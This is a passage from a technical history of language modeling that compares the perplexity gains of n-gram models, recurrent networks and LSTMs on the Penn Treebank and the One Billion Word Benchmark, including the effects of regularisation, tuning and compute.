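| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 221 | |
| One fixed network | 171 | 0.37 |
| One fixed network and the 5-gram | 152 | 0.54 |
| Three fixed networks | 151 | 0.55 |
| Three fixed networks and the 5-gram | 143 | 0.63 |
| Three networks that keep learning | 128 | 0.79 |
| Three networks that keep learning and the 5-gram | 121 | 0.87 |
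| Best mixture of fixed and learning networks | 112 | 0.98 |

Replacing the 5-gram with one fixed network accounts for 0.37 of the 0.98 bits. The rest came from averaging and from learning during the test. The 5-gram used neither, though a cache would have been easy to add.

Learning during the test also helped speech recognition much less than it helped perplexity. It saved 0.24 bits when the three networks were averaged with the 5-gram, but the word error rate fell only from 11.3% to 11.1%. On a second set of recordings, networks that kept learning did worse than fixed ones. Adding three fixed networks to a 5-gram trained on all 37 million words reduced the word error rate from 17.2% to 15.5%, but adding three that kept learning reduced it only to 16.3%, probably because the test sentences did not follow one another.

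A harder test used recordings of meetings and a strong existing recogniser, whose n-gram model was trained on more than 1.3 billion words. The recogniser's error rate was 24.1%. A single fixed network trained on 5.4 million words of meeting and telephone transcripts reached 24.2%, compared with 25.7% for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram trained on the same transcripts. Averaging this network with the large n-gram model lowered the error rate to 23.3%, a relative reduction of 3%. The reduction of about 5% reported in the abstract again comes from three networks that kept learning during testing.

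### Every method on the same million words

Ten years after Goodman's combined model, *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues, 2011) again compared and combined language models, this time including neural networks. Other researchers supplied the output of their own models on the Penn Treebank, so the comparison used a carefully tuned version of each method. The last column of the table gives each model's weight in an average of all of them.

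| Model | Perplexity alone | With Kneser-Ney 5-gram | With 5-gram and cache | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing trigram | 165.2 | | | 0 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 141.2 | | | 0 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram and cache | 125.7 | | | 0.079 |
| Maximum entropy, 5-gram features | 142.1 | 138.7 | 124.5 | 0 |
| Word classes | 170.1 | 126.3 | 115.6 | 0 |
| Random forest | 131.9 | 131.3 | 117.5 | 0.106 |
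| Structured (parser) | 146.1 | 125.5 | 114.4 | 0.020 |
| Within and across sentences | 116.6 | 110.0 | 108.7 | 0.084 |
| Log-bilinear | 144.5 | 115.2 | 105.8 | 0 |
| Feedforward network | 140.2 | 116.7 | 106.6 | 0 |
| Feedforward network with parser | 131.3 | 110.0 | 101.5 | 0.083 |
| One fixed recurrent network | 124.7 | 105.7 | 97.5 | in group |
| One recurrent network that keeps learning | 123.2 | 102.7 | 98.0 | in group |
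| Group of fixed recurrent networks | 102.1 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 0.323 |
| Group of recurrent networks that keep learning | 101.0 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 0.306 |
| All models | 83.5 | | | 1 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, each built from randomly chosen questions about the previous words. The "within and across sentences" model is a mixture of a cache-like model, skipped-word contexts and word classes. Its perplexity was 116.6, so these older techniques combined still beat a single recurrent network by 0.10 bits.

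The table also suggests that the recurrent state held little information from earlier sentences. Adding a cache saves 0.17 bits for the plain 5-gram, 0.13 when the 5-gram is averaged with a feedforward network, and 0.12 when it is averaged with a recurrent one. If the recurrent network had carried much over from earlier sentences, the cache should have saved far less, as it does for the "within and across sentences" model, where it saves only 0.02 bits. Mikolov concluded in his thesis that the recurrent network's advantage came from better use of short contexts, which vanishing gradients would explain.

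### What the weights reveal about overlap

The two recurrent groups hold 63% of the weight, but most of the gain remains without them. When Mikolov left them out, the other models reached a perplexity of 92.0, which is 0.62 bits better than the 5-gram. Putting the recurrent networks back raised the saving to 0.76 bits. The older methods likewise add little to the recurrent networks. The two recurrent groups reached 86.2 when combined with only the 5-gram and its cache, and adding all the other models saved just 0.05 bits more. Each set of methods had captured most of the gain available from the other.

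A model can get a weight of zero and still be useful. The plain 5-gram gets zero because the version with a cache already contains it, and the random forest has a Kneser-Ney 4-gram built in. The class model has the worst perplexity in the table, yet it saves 0.16 bits when averaged with the 5-gram. The random forest has a much better perplexity alone but saves only 0.10 bits. Once all the models are in the mixture, the class model adds nothing, since other models also group similar words.

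Mikolov and colleagues fitted these weights on the test set itself, because they did not have every model's scores on the held-out set. Fitting on the test set normally invalidates a result, but about a dozen weights cannot adapt much to 82,000 words. They also tried setting the weights during the test, based on how well each model had predicted the preceding words, which required no tuning text. With some extra networks that learned faster during the test, this version reached a perplexity of 79.4, compared with 80.5 for fixed weights.

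### The gain on equal terms

The final 79.4 is 52% below the Good-Turing trigram and 44% below the Kneser-Ney 5-gram. Both comparisons set a large group of models, some of them still learning, against one fixed table of counts. In his thesis, Mikolov himself calls it unfair to leave a simple cache out of the baseline when the new method uses long contexts. The scores above allow several better-matched comparisons:

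| Comparison on the Penn Treebank | Perplexities | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal: one 5-gram against a group of networks that keep learning | 141.2 and 101.0 | 0.48 |
| One 5-gram against one fixed recurrent network | 141.2 and 124.7 | 0.18 |
| 5-gram with cache against one recurrent network that keeps learning | 125.7 and 123.2 | 0.03 |
| 5-gram with cache, before and after adding one fixed recurrent network | 125.7 and 97.5 | 0.37 |
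| One feedforward network against one fixed recurrent network | 140.2 and 124.7 | 0.17 |
| All other models, before and after adding recurrent networks | 92.0 and 83.5 | 0.14 |

Replacing a 5-gram with a single network saved 0.18 bits, and averaging more than 20 recurrent networks saved a further 0.29 bits. Schwenk had found that groups of feedforward networks also do better than single ones, so little of the 0.29 bits can be credited to recurrence.

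Adding a recurrent network to an existing system could bring a larger gain, because the network and the n-gram model make different errors. Adding one to a 5-gram model with a cache saved 0.37 bits. Adding a feedforward network instead saved 0.24 bits, so the recurrent design accounted for only 0.13 bits of the gain.

Even that may partly reflect how well researchers could train feedforward networks at the time. In 2017, Chelba and colleagues trained a feedforward network with dropout that reached a perplexity of 126, against 131 for their simple recurrent network, when both used only the previous eight words. It also saved 0.18 bits per word over their Kneser-Ney model, the same as the 2011 recurrent network had saved over its 5-gram. On this small corpus, a better training method therefore helped about as much as a recurrent state, which has no fixed limit on how many earlier words it can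 draw on.

### Larger corpora needed larger networks

Goodman had found that the gains from caches and several other refinements shrank as the corpus grew. Mikolov and colleagues found the opposite for recurrent networks. On newspaper text, averaging a network with the 5-gram saved 0.32 bits with 223,000 words of training text, 0.50 with 6.4 million and 0.67 with 37 million. The relative reduction in word errors grew as well, from 11% at 675,000 words to 16% at 37 million. (The perplexities themselves do not match those of the 2010 paper. With 6.4 million words the 5-gram scored 283 here and 221 there, so only differences within each paper are meaningful.)

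However, the networks grew along with the corpus. When Mikolov kept the hidden layer at 20 or 80 units and increased the training text to 400 million words, the gain over the n-gram model shrank. A small network has to use its few units for common phrases that an n-gram model stores. Keeping the gain therefore required a larger hidden layer, and each training step takes more computation as the hidden layer or vocabulary grows.

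### Two ways to make training affordable

As in feedforward networks, most of the work is in the output layer. With 200 hidden units and a vocabulary of 10,000, updating the state takes 40,000 multiplications and scoring every word takes 2 million. The remedy was to sort the vocabulary into classes and predict the next word in two stages:

P(w | s) = P(class of w | s) × P(w | class of w, s)

With 100 classes and 100 words in the right class, the network computes only 200 scores, which takes 40,000 multiplications. Goodman had used this method to speed up maximum entropy models, and Morin and Bengio's tree extended it to many levels. Mikolov and colleagues assigned words to classes by frequency alone. With 20 classes, each covers about 5% of the running text, so one class contains only "the" and the last classes contain thousands of rare words.

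| Penn Treebank, 200 hidden units | Minutes per pass | Perplexity | Averaged with 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full output layer | 154 | 123 | 106 |
| 2,000 classes | 25.3 | 128 | 109 |
| 400 classes | 10.9 | 134 | 112 |
| 100 classes | 9.1 | 136 | 114 |

Training ran about 15 times faster. With 100 classes, the loss of accuracy was 0.14 bits, nearly all that backpropagation through time had gained, though Mikolov and his colleagues describe the loss as small. Averaging the network's predictions with those of the 5-gram reduced the loss to 0.10 bits. Mikolov estimated that the speed-up could be ten times greater for vocabularies above 100,000 words.

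The second device allows the hidden layer to stay small. A maximum entropy model with n-gram features is equivalent to a neural network without a hidden layer, so Mikolov added such a model to the recurrent network as a set of direct connections. Each word's score is then the sum of a part from the hidden state and a part from the weights of the n-grams that match the last few words. There are too many possible n-grams to give each its own weight, so a simple formula assigns them to places in a table of fixed size. Some n-grams share a place, and the most frequent one largely determines the weight stored there.

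Training both parts together leaves the hidden layer free to learn what the n-grams miss. Mikolov tested this on broadcast news, with about 400 million words of training text and a vocabulary of 82,000:

| Broadcast news | Perplexity alone | Averaged with Kneser-Ney 4-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 4-gram | 140 | |
| Recurrent, 80 units | 183 | 127 |
| Recurrent, 80 units, with n-gram features | 123 | 113 |
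| Recurrent, 640 units | 116 | 102 |

Training the 80-unit network jointly with n-gram features changed its result from 0.39 bits worse than the 4-gram to 0.19 bits better. Averaging separately trained models worked much less well. In speech recognition, a jointly trained network with 40 units had a word error rate of 12.4%, the same as a plain network with 320 units, while the 4-gram had 13.1%. Mikolov roughly estimated that this reduced training time from "many weeks to a few days". Chelba and colleagues later used joint training as one of several techniques that made networks 20 to 50 times faster to train on a billion words.

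For the broadcast news networks, Mikolov also discarded the least relevant fifth of the corpus and arranged the rest so that training ended with the text most like the development set. This lowered the 80-unit network's perplexity from 204 to 183, or 0.16 bits, compared with training on all the text in random order. The 4-gram did not benefit, since the order of the training text does not affect an n-gram model and discarding the same text left its perplexity about the same.

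### Supplying the topic from outside

Since training could not teach a simple recurrent network to store the subject of a document, Mikolov and Zweig (2012), in *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, computed the subject separately and gave it to the network as an extra input, f(t):

s(t) = sigmoid(U w(t) + W s(t−1) + F f(t))

y(t) = softmax(V s(t) + G f(t))

F and G are also tables of learned weights. The topics come from Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each word then has a vector containing its probability for each topic. To get the topic vector, the program multiplies the vectors of the previous 50 words and rescales the result to sum to 1. With two topics, if "shares" has the vector (0.8, 0.2) and "bank" has (0.7, 0.3), the products are 0.56 and 0.06, which rescale to about (0.90,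 0.10). A network with 100 units had a perplexity of 142.1 without topics and 128.1 with topic vectors computed this way. Full topic inference at every word would be much slower and lowered the perplexity only slightly more, to 126.4.

| Penn Treebank | Alone | With 5-gram | With 5-gram and cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 124.7 | 105.7 | 97.5 |
| Recurrent network with topic vector | 113.7 | 98.3 | 92.0 |
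| Bits saved by the topic vector | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A cache cuts the saving from topic information by more than a third, because it also picks up a document's subject from recent words. Adding eight topic networks to the earlier mixture of all models lowered the best Penn Treebank perplexity from 78.8 to 74.1. Both figures are for mixtures of models, so the fair measure of the advance is the difference between them, 0.09 bits per word.

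In speech recognition, the benefit of adding topics depended on the size of the network. Mikolov and Zweig used joint networks trained on 37 million words and reset the topic vector at each sentence. With 10 hidden units, topics reduced the word error rate on the test set from 16.2% to 15.8%. With 200 units, the error rate fell only from 14.7% to 14.6%, although perplexity still fell from 89 to 84.

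## Finding where the gains of LSTMs came from

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to solve the vanishing gradient problem of simple recurrent networks. By the end of 2017, LSTMs had lowered the best perplexity of a single network on the Penn Treebank from about 114 to 54 without more training text. The LSTM's design had hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from more careful tuning and from methods that stop a large network from memorising its training text.

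### How an LSTM keeps its memory

Each unit of an LSTM has a memory cell, c, and three gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes at every word from the current input, x(t), and its own previous output, h(t−1):

input gate: i = sigmoid(Wᵢ x(t) + Uᵢ h(t−1))

forget gate: f = sigmoid(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1))

output gate: o = sigmoid(Wₒ x(t) + Uₒ h(t−1))

candidate value: g = tanh(W_g x(t) + U_g h(t−1))

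new cell: c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

new output: h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

The W and U tables hold learned weights. The forget gate, which Felix Gers added in 1999, sets how much of the old cell value stays. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

Take again a unit that tracks whether a bracket is open, starting with an empty cell. Suppose the weighted sum inside the forget gate is 4.6 for most words and −4.6 for a closing bracket. The sigmoid turns these into 0.99 and 0.01:

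| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening bracket | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| ordinary word | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.94 |
| ordinary word | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| closing bracket | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The simple recurrent unit also stored the bracket, so the LSTM's advantage is in training. As the error passes back through the LSTM's cell, each step multiplies it by the forget gate's value, which is 0.99 here. After five words, 95% of the error remains in the LSTM, compared with two millionths in the simple unit. After 50 words, 61% remains in the LSTM.

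### A modest gain over simple recurrent networks

*LSTM Neural Networks for Language Modeling* (Sundermeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2012) introduced LSTMs to language modeling. On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM's perplexity was consistently about 8% lower than that of a simple recurrent network with the same number of hidden units, a reduction of 0.12 bits per word. With 150 units, the LSTM had 7.6 million weights and the simple network 3.0 million, because each gate needed its own weight for every word in the vocabulary. Enlarging the simple network to 7.1 million weights brought no significant improvement, so the LSTM's size does not explain its gain.

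These first LSTMs made little use of distant words. They processed one sentence at a time, about 21 words on average. Joining two sentences helped slightly, but much longer sequences made perplexity significantly worse. In a French speech recogniser, averaging an LSTM with a Kneser-Ney 4-gram lowered the word error rate from 17.6% to 17.3%. The LSTM was trained on 27 million words and the 4-gram on more than 4 billion.

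Other early scores suggest a modest gain. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) lists Penn Treebank perplexities for networks trained without dropout, including 123 for a simple recurrent network and 117 for an LSTM, a difference of 0.07 bits. A recurrent network with extra layers but no gates had reached 107.5.

### Dropout made large networks useful

The Penn Treebank is so small that a network with tens of millions of weights can largely memorise it. In *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained LSTMs without dropout and stopped training early to limit the memorising. An LSTM with 20 million weights had a perplexity of 121.7, and one with 66 million did worse, at 127.4.

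Researchers had found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, worked poorly in recurrent networks because it damaged the network's memory at every word. If dropout erased each stored number with a probability of one half at every word, a number would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten words.

Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, solved this by applying dropout only to connections from one layer to the next, not to those from one word to the next. In a network with two LSTM layers, information then passes through dropout three times on its way to a prediction, however long the network has stored it.

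| LSTM, Penn Treebank | Units per layer | Dropout | Passes through the text | Time on one graphics processor | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | none | 13 | 2–3 hours | 114.5 |
| Medium | 650 | 50% | 39 | half a day | 82.7 |
| Large | 1,500 | 65% | 55 | one day | 78.4 |

The large network's loss was 0.55 bits per word lower than the small one's, a gain more than four times what Sundermeyer and colleagues got by replacing simple units with LSTM units. Its perplexity was also lower than the 80.0 from averaging ten small LSTMs, and slightly lower than the 79.4 that Mikolov and colleagues reached in 2011 by mixing many kinds of model. Averaging 38 large LSTMs reduced perplexity further, to 68.7.

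### The Penn Treebank record from 2014 to 2017

The following table covers single networks whose weights stay fixed during the test. Most of the parameter counts come from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017). The last column gives each network's improvement over the Kneser-Ney 5-gram, which has a perplexity of 141.2.

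| Year | Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Small LSTM, no dropout | 5 million | 114.5 | 0.30 |
| 2014 | Large LSTM with dropout | 66 million | 78.4 | 0.85 |
| 2015 | Variational dropout | 66 million | 75.2 | 0.91 |
| 2016 | Standard dropout, tied word vectors | 51 million | 74.3 | 0.93 |
| 2016 | Variational dropout, tied vectors, extra training target | 51 million | 68.5 | 1.04 |
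| 2016 | Recurrent highway network, tied vectors | 23 million | 65.4 | 1.11 |
| 2016 | Machine-designed cell, tied vectors | 54 million | 62.4 | 1.18 |
| 2017 | Retuned standard LSTM, tied vectors | 24 million | 58.3 | 1.28 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM, tied vectors | 24 million | 57.3 | 1.30 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM with mixture of softmaxes | 22 million | 54.4 | 1.38 |

Gal and Ghahramani introduced variational dropout, which picks the units to erase once per training sequence and erases the same ones at every word. Each stored number is therefore either erased or kept for the whole sequence, so dropout can also act on the recurrent connections. The method also deletes every occurrence of some words from the input, so "the dog and the cat" might lose both uses of "the" but never just one. Variational dropout improved on Zaremba and colleagues' large LSTM by 0.06 bits. Running the test 1,000 times with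 different units erased and averaging the predictions lowered perplexity further, to 73.4, but that resembles averaging a group of models. *Zoneout* (2016) describes a related method that makes random units keep their previous value instead of erasing them. Adding this to the large LSTM lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 77.4.

Tying uses one table of word vectors for both input and output. With 10,000 words and 1,500 numbers per vector, this removes 15 million of the large LSTM's 66 million weights. It also updates the input vectors of rare words more often. Without tying, each training step adjusts every word's output vector but only the current word's input vector. Press and Wolf found that tying worsened the large LSTM's perplexity on the training text from 37.8 to 48.5 but improved it on the test text from 78.4 to 74.3, as one would expect if tying reduces memorising.

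Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016) reached the same idea from theory in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*. They added a training target that gives partial credit to words whose vectors resemble the correct word's, and showed that in an idealised case this pushes the two tables towards the same solution. In large networks, tying alone brought most of the benefit.

Tying matters less as networks grow. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), the word tables hold 73% of the weights in a 70-million-parameter model but only 9% in a 2.8-billion-parameter version. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) says tying is still standard in many small and medium-sized models, though several of the largest have abandoned it.

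Recurrent highway networks process each word in several gated steps before moving to the next. Each step mixes the old state with a new value:

s(step) = t × h + (1 − t) × s(step − 1)

Here h is the new value and t is a gate between 0 and 1. In *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016), Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues reported that going from one step per word to ten lowered perplexity from 90.6 to 65.4 with the same number of parameters. They credited this gain of 0.47 bits to depth alone. The machine-designed cell came from a program that proposed and tested thousands of recurrent designs on the Penn Treebank itself.

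AWD-LSTM went back to an ordinary three-layer LSTM. Merity and colleagues set a random half of its recurrent weights to zero for each training sequence, and took the average of the weights over the last part of training as the final network. They also shortened the word vectors to 400 numbers and used several smaller safeguards against memorising. They then removed each part in turn:

| Part removed from AWD-LSTM | Perplexity | Bits lost |
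|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | |
| Dropout of recurrent weights | 68.9 | 0.27 |
| Short word vectors | 65.6 | 0.20 |
| Averaging of weights | 63.7 | 0.15 |
| Dropout of whole words | 62.7 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) | 61.0 | 0.09 |
| Penalties on large or fast-changing outputs | 60.3 | 0.07 |
| Training sequences of varying length | 58.9 | 0.04 |
| A second, shorter round of training | 58.8 | 0.04 |

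The losses from removing each part add up to almost 1 bit, but the complete model is only 0.45 bits better than Zaremba and colleagues' large LSTM, so they can't be shares of the gain. The parts depend on one another, and a network tuned with all of them does worse when one is removed.

Yang and colleagues changed the output layer to average several softmaxes. A single softmax computes every word's score from one short vector, which limits the probability distributions it can produce. Suppose each word vector is a single number and three words have the values −1, 0 and 1. The probability of the middle word is then the geometric mean of the other two in every context, so the network can't make both outer words likely and the middle one unlikely. Averaging two softmaxes removes this limit, because one can give most of its probability to the first word and the other to the third, for average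 probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49.

With 15 softmaxes, AWD-LSTM improved by 0.07 bits, but training took two to three times as long. A control with the extra layer but only one softmax achieved nearly half of that gain on the Penn Treebank, but none on WikiText-2, which contains about two million words from Wikipedia. The mixture helped more on a lower-cased version of the One Billion Word Benchmark, where perplexity fell from 42.8 to 37.1, an improvement of 0.21 bits. *onóna* (2026) reports that mixing two softmaxes, each with its own tied table, improved validation loss in eleven of twelve comparisons.

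The training text stayed at 929,000 words, but the number of training passes over it grew. The small LSTM of 2014 made 13 passes and the large one made 55. AWD-LSTM made 750 before its second round of training, for a total of about 700 million words. Without dropout and similar methods, that many passes would have been useless or harmful.

### Models that adapt during the test

Models that adapt to the test text during evaluation reach even lower perplexities. The neural cache of Edouard Grave and colleagues needs no additional training. It stores the network's recent hidden states and the word that followed each, then raises the probability of words that followed states similar to the current one. Dynamic evaluation keeps training the network during the test, as Mikolov and colleagues did in 2010.

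| Test perplexity | Fixed | With neural cache | With dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of 2016, Penn Treebank | 82.3 | 72.1 | |
| AWD-LSTM, Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 52.8 | 51.1 |
| AWD-LSTM with mixture, Penn Treebank | 54.4 | | 47.7 |
| AWD-LSTM, WikiText-2 | 65.8 | 52.0 | 44.3 |

*Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) found that its method beat the cache on both corpora. The method lowered AWD-LSTM's cross-entropy by 0.17 bits per word on the Penn Treebank and 0.57 on WikiText-2. The gain was larger on WikiText-2 probably because Wikipedia articles repeat names that the Penn Treebank's small vocabulary leaves out. Merity and colleagues found that much of the cache's benefit on WikiText-2 came from words such as "Churchill" and "Meridian", while it made predictions of common words like "of" slightly worse.

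Even the best LSTMs of 2017 were poor at reusing words from earlier in the document. Adding a neural cache to AWD-LSTM lowered its loss on the Penn Treebank by 0.12 bits per word, not much less than the 0.17 bits that an ordinary cache had gained for a 5-gram model. The cache should have added little if the LSTM was already making good use of those earlier words.

### Retuning old and new designs alike

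In most papers from this period, researchers tuned their own new design carefully and copied the scores of older ones. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned the standard LSTM, the recurrent highway network and the machine-designed cell in the same way. They fixed each model's size at 10 or 24 million parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, the strength of weight decay, several dropout rates and the split of parameters between word vectors and recurrent layers. Even with so few settings, the search needed thousands of evaluations to converge. The best four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

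| Perplexity | Penn Treebank, as first published | Penn Treebank, retuned, 24 million parameters | WikiText-2, retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Machine-designed cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different random starting weights and judged that a gap of 1 point of perplexity is reliable on these corpora. The LSTM's lead over the machine-designed cell on the Penn Treebank is therefore real but small. Its lead is larger on WikiText-2, perhaps because the program had selected that cell for its performance on the Penn Treebank.

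The comparison is slightly uneven. Melis and colleagues ran the highway network with five steps per word instead of the published version's ten, and they acknowledge that their set-up may somehow favor LSTMs. Their LSTM also had small modifications, such as shortcuts from each layer to the output and a cap on the input gate. Removing the cap raised the four-layer network's perplexity by 3 points but slightly improved a smaller network.

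Even so, the result casts doubt on much of the credit given to new architectures. Between the large LSTM of 2014 and the machine-designed cell of 2016, the record perplexity fell from 78.4 to 62.4, a gain of 0.33 bits that seemed to come from better designs. But a standard LSTM with less than half as many parameters as the 2016 cell could do better. The 0.47 bits that Zilly and colleagues credited to depth look doubtful for the same reason. They describe their one-step network, which scored 90.6, as essentially a basic variant of an LSTM layer, yet Melis and colleagues got 59.5 from a one-layer LSTM of similar size. The settings in the depth experiment probably suited the deeper versions better.

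Changing only a model's settings can affect its perplexity more than most inventions did. When Yang and colleagues trained a plain AWD-LSTM with the settings they had chosen for their mixture, its perplexity rose from 58.95 to 74.86. This increase of 0.34 bits was more than four times the improvement from the mixture.

These lessons apply to small corpora, where memorising is the main danger. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, Yang and colleagues did not use dropout because it helped neither of their models.

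### Limiting how far back the LSTM can read

An LSTM might beat an n-gram model because it uses more context or because it makes better use of the same context. To separate the two, Chelba and colleagues built LSTMs that read only the previous n−1 words, make one prediction and then discard their state. Comparing these with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram and an ordinary LSTM splits the gain into three steps:

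| Step | Penn Treebank | Bits saved | Share | One Billion Word, two-layer LSTM | Bits saved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Kneser-Ney to an LSTM with the same four words | 143 → 106 | 0.43 | 56% | 68 → 68 | 0 | 0% |
| From four words to twelve | 106 → 90 | 0.24 | 31% | 68 → 46 | 0.56 | 85% |
| From twelve words to no limit | 90 → 84 | 0.10 | 13% | 46 → 43 | 0.10 | 15% |

On the Penn Treebank, more than half of the LSTM's gain over the Kneser-Ney model came from better estimates based on the same four preceding words. Only 8.6% of the five-word sequences in the test text occurred in the training text, so the Kneser-Ney model usually had to fall back on shorter sequences, while the LSTM could draw on similar ones.

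The share of the gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. A Kneser-Ney 9-gram also has a perplexity of 143, so lengthening the context first would give longer context no credit and the LSTM nearly all of it. Longer context helps only a model that can generalize to word sequences it did not see in training.

The last step on the Penn Treebank also mixes two changes, because it removes the word limit and lets the LSTM carry its memory across sentence boundaries. The LSTM with a perplexity of 84 does this, while the limited ones at 106 and 90 use only words from the current sentence. Limited LSTMs that read across boundaries scored 104 and 91, which changes the three shares to 60%, 25% and 15%. When all the models stay within the sentence, the ordinary LSTM scores 95, which is worse than the one limited to twelve words. Chelba and colleagues had tuned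 the limited networks for this corpus but took the ordinary LSTM's settings from a tutorial, so a better-tuned one might have closed the gap. They estimated the useful memory of an LSTM at roughly 9 to 13 words.

Long-distance training signals, the original reason for the LSTM's design, seem to have contributed little to its gains. Training usually cuts the text into segments and passes errors back only within each one. When Chelba and colleagues shortened the segments from 35 words to 4, perplexity on the Penn Treebank rose only from 84 to 88, or 0.07 bits per word. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, shortening the segments to five words made no difference.

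Yet the LSTM did much better than other designs in the same experiment. Given eight words of context, it reached a perplexity of 93, against 131 for the simple recurrent network. That is a gap of 0.49 bits, whereas Sundermeyer and colleagues found a gap of 0.12 bits without dropout. Gates may matter more once dropout makes large networks usable. But the two networks also differed in training method, and the LSTM could have several layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the gates alone.

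With about 800 times as much text, the LSTM's advantage when limited to the same four words disappeared. Counts had become reliable enough for short contexts that a two-layer LSTM only matched Kneser-Ney, and a one-layer LSTM did slightly worse, with a perplexity of 70. The LSTM gained by using contexts too long for counting. The zero in the table may slightly understate the advantage from four words, because Chelba and colleagues did not tune the limited networks for this corpus, and these LSTMs were small compared with the largest of the time. *Investigation on LSTM Recurrent N-gram Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Tüske, Schlüter and Ney, 2018) used up to six LSTM layers and newer training methods to reduce perplexity by nearly 50%, or almost one bit per word, compared with count models in three domains.

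## Calculating the perplexity gained per unit of compute

The best LSTMs on the Penn Treebank trained on the same 929,000 words hundreds of times, so part of their improvement came from extra computation. The effect of computation is easier to measure on the One Billion Word Benchmark, because all models train on the same 829 million words and predict the same test words, and several papers from 2013 to 2017 report training times. Over most of the range these papers cover, doubling the computation reduced the loss by about 0.1 bits per word. The LSTMs of 2016 needed roughly as much arithmetic as the recurrent networks of 2013 to reach the same perplexity. The first clear reduction in the arithmetic needed came in 2017, with networks that use a small part of their weights for each word.

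### Processor-hours in 2013

Chelba and colleagues list the training hours and the number of processors for each of their models:

| Model | Hours × processors | Processor-hours | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical maximum entropy 4-gram | 3 × 1 | 3 | 101.3 |
| Katz 5-gram | 2 × 100 | 200 | 79.9 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 3 × 100 | 300 | 67.6 |
| Binary maximum entropy 5-gram | 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 | 115.4 |
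| Recurrent, 256 units, with n-gram features | 60 × 24 | 1,440 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent, 512 units, with n-gram features | 120 × 24 | 2,880 | 54.5 |
| Recurrent, 1,024 units, with n-gram features | 240 × 24 | 5,760 | 51.3 |

Each recurrent network trained jointly with a maximum entropy model, as Mikolov did, for ten passes over the corpus. Doubling the hidden units doubled the processor-hours. The first doubling lowered cross-entropy by 0.10 bits per word and the second by 0.09. Moving from Kneser-Ney to the smallest network lowered it by 0.21 bits per word and used 4.8 times the processor-hours.

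Processor-hours are a poor basis for comparing different programs, as the two pure maximum entropy models show. The hierarchical model, which finds each word through a tree, trained in three hours on one processor. The binary model splits the task into separate yes-or-no predictions so that thousands of machines can share the work. It took 5,000 processor-hours, about 1,700 times as many, and had a worse perplexity. That figure excludes the preparation of its training examples, which took another 7.25 hours on 500 machines.

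### Recurrent networks on a graphics processor

A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of multiplications at once, which suits neural networks. Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, trained simple recurrent networks on a single GPU, a GTX Titan. With more than 1,024 hidden units, their program ran about 100 times as fast as Mikolov's on one processor core. They limited the networks to 64,000 words and used a Kneser-Ney 5-gram for the rest, so every network score here is an average with that 5-gram:

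| Hidden units | Training hours | Perplexity | Bits saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (5-gram alone) | 0.5 | 66.9 | |
| 128 | 6 | 60.8 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 16 | 57.3 | 0.09 |
| 512 | 26 | 53.2 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 48.9 | 0.12 |
| 2,048 | 103 | 45.2 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 341 | 42.4 | 0.09 |

From the smallest network to the largest, training time grew 57-fold and cross-entropy fell by 0.52 bits, again about 0.09 bits per doubling. The last step was less efficient, taking 3.3 times as long to reduce cross-entropy by 0.09 bits.

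The 5-gram took 30 minutes to build, while Chelba and colleagues used 300 processor-hours for theirs. Much of the difference is probably overhead, since they note that programs spread over many machines lose a lot of time to communication and file access.

### How large LSTMs became affordable

*Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016), from a team at Google, lowered the best perplexity of a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. The team trained LSTMs with up to 8,192 units per layer on 32 Tesla K40 GPUs, and used two techniques to keep the amount of computation manageable.

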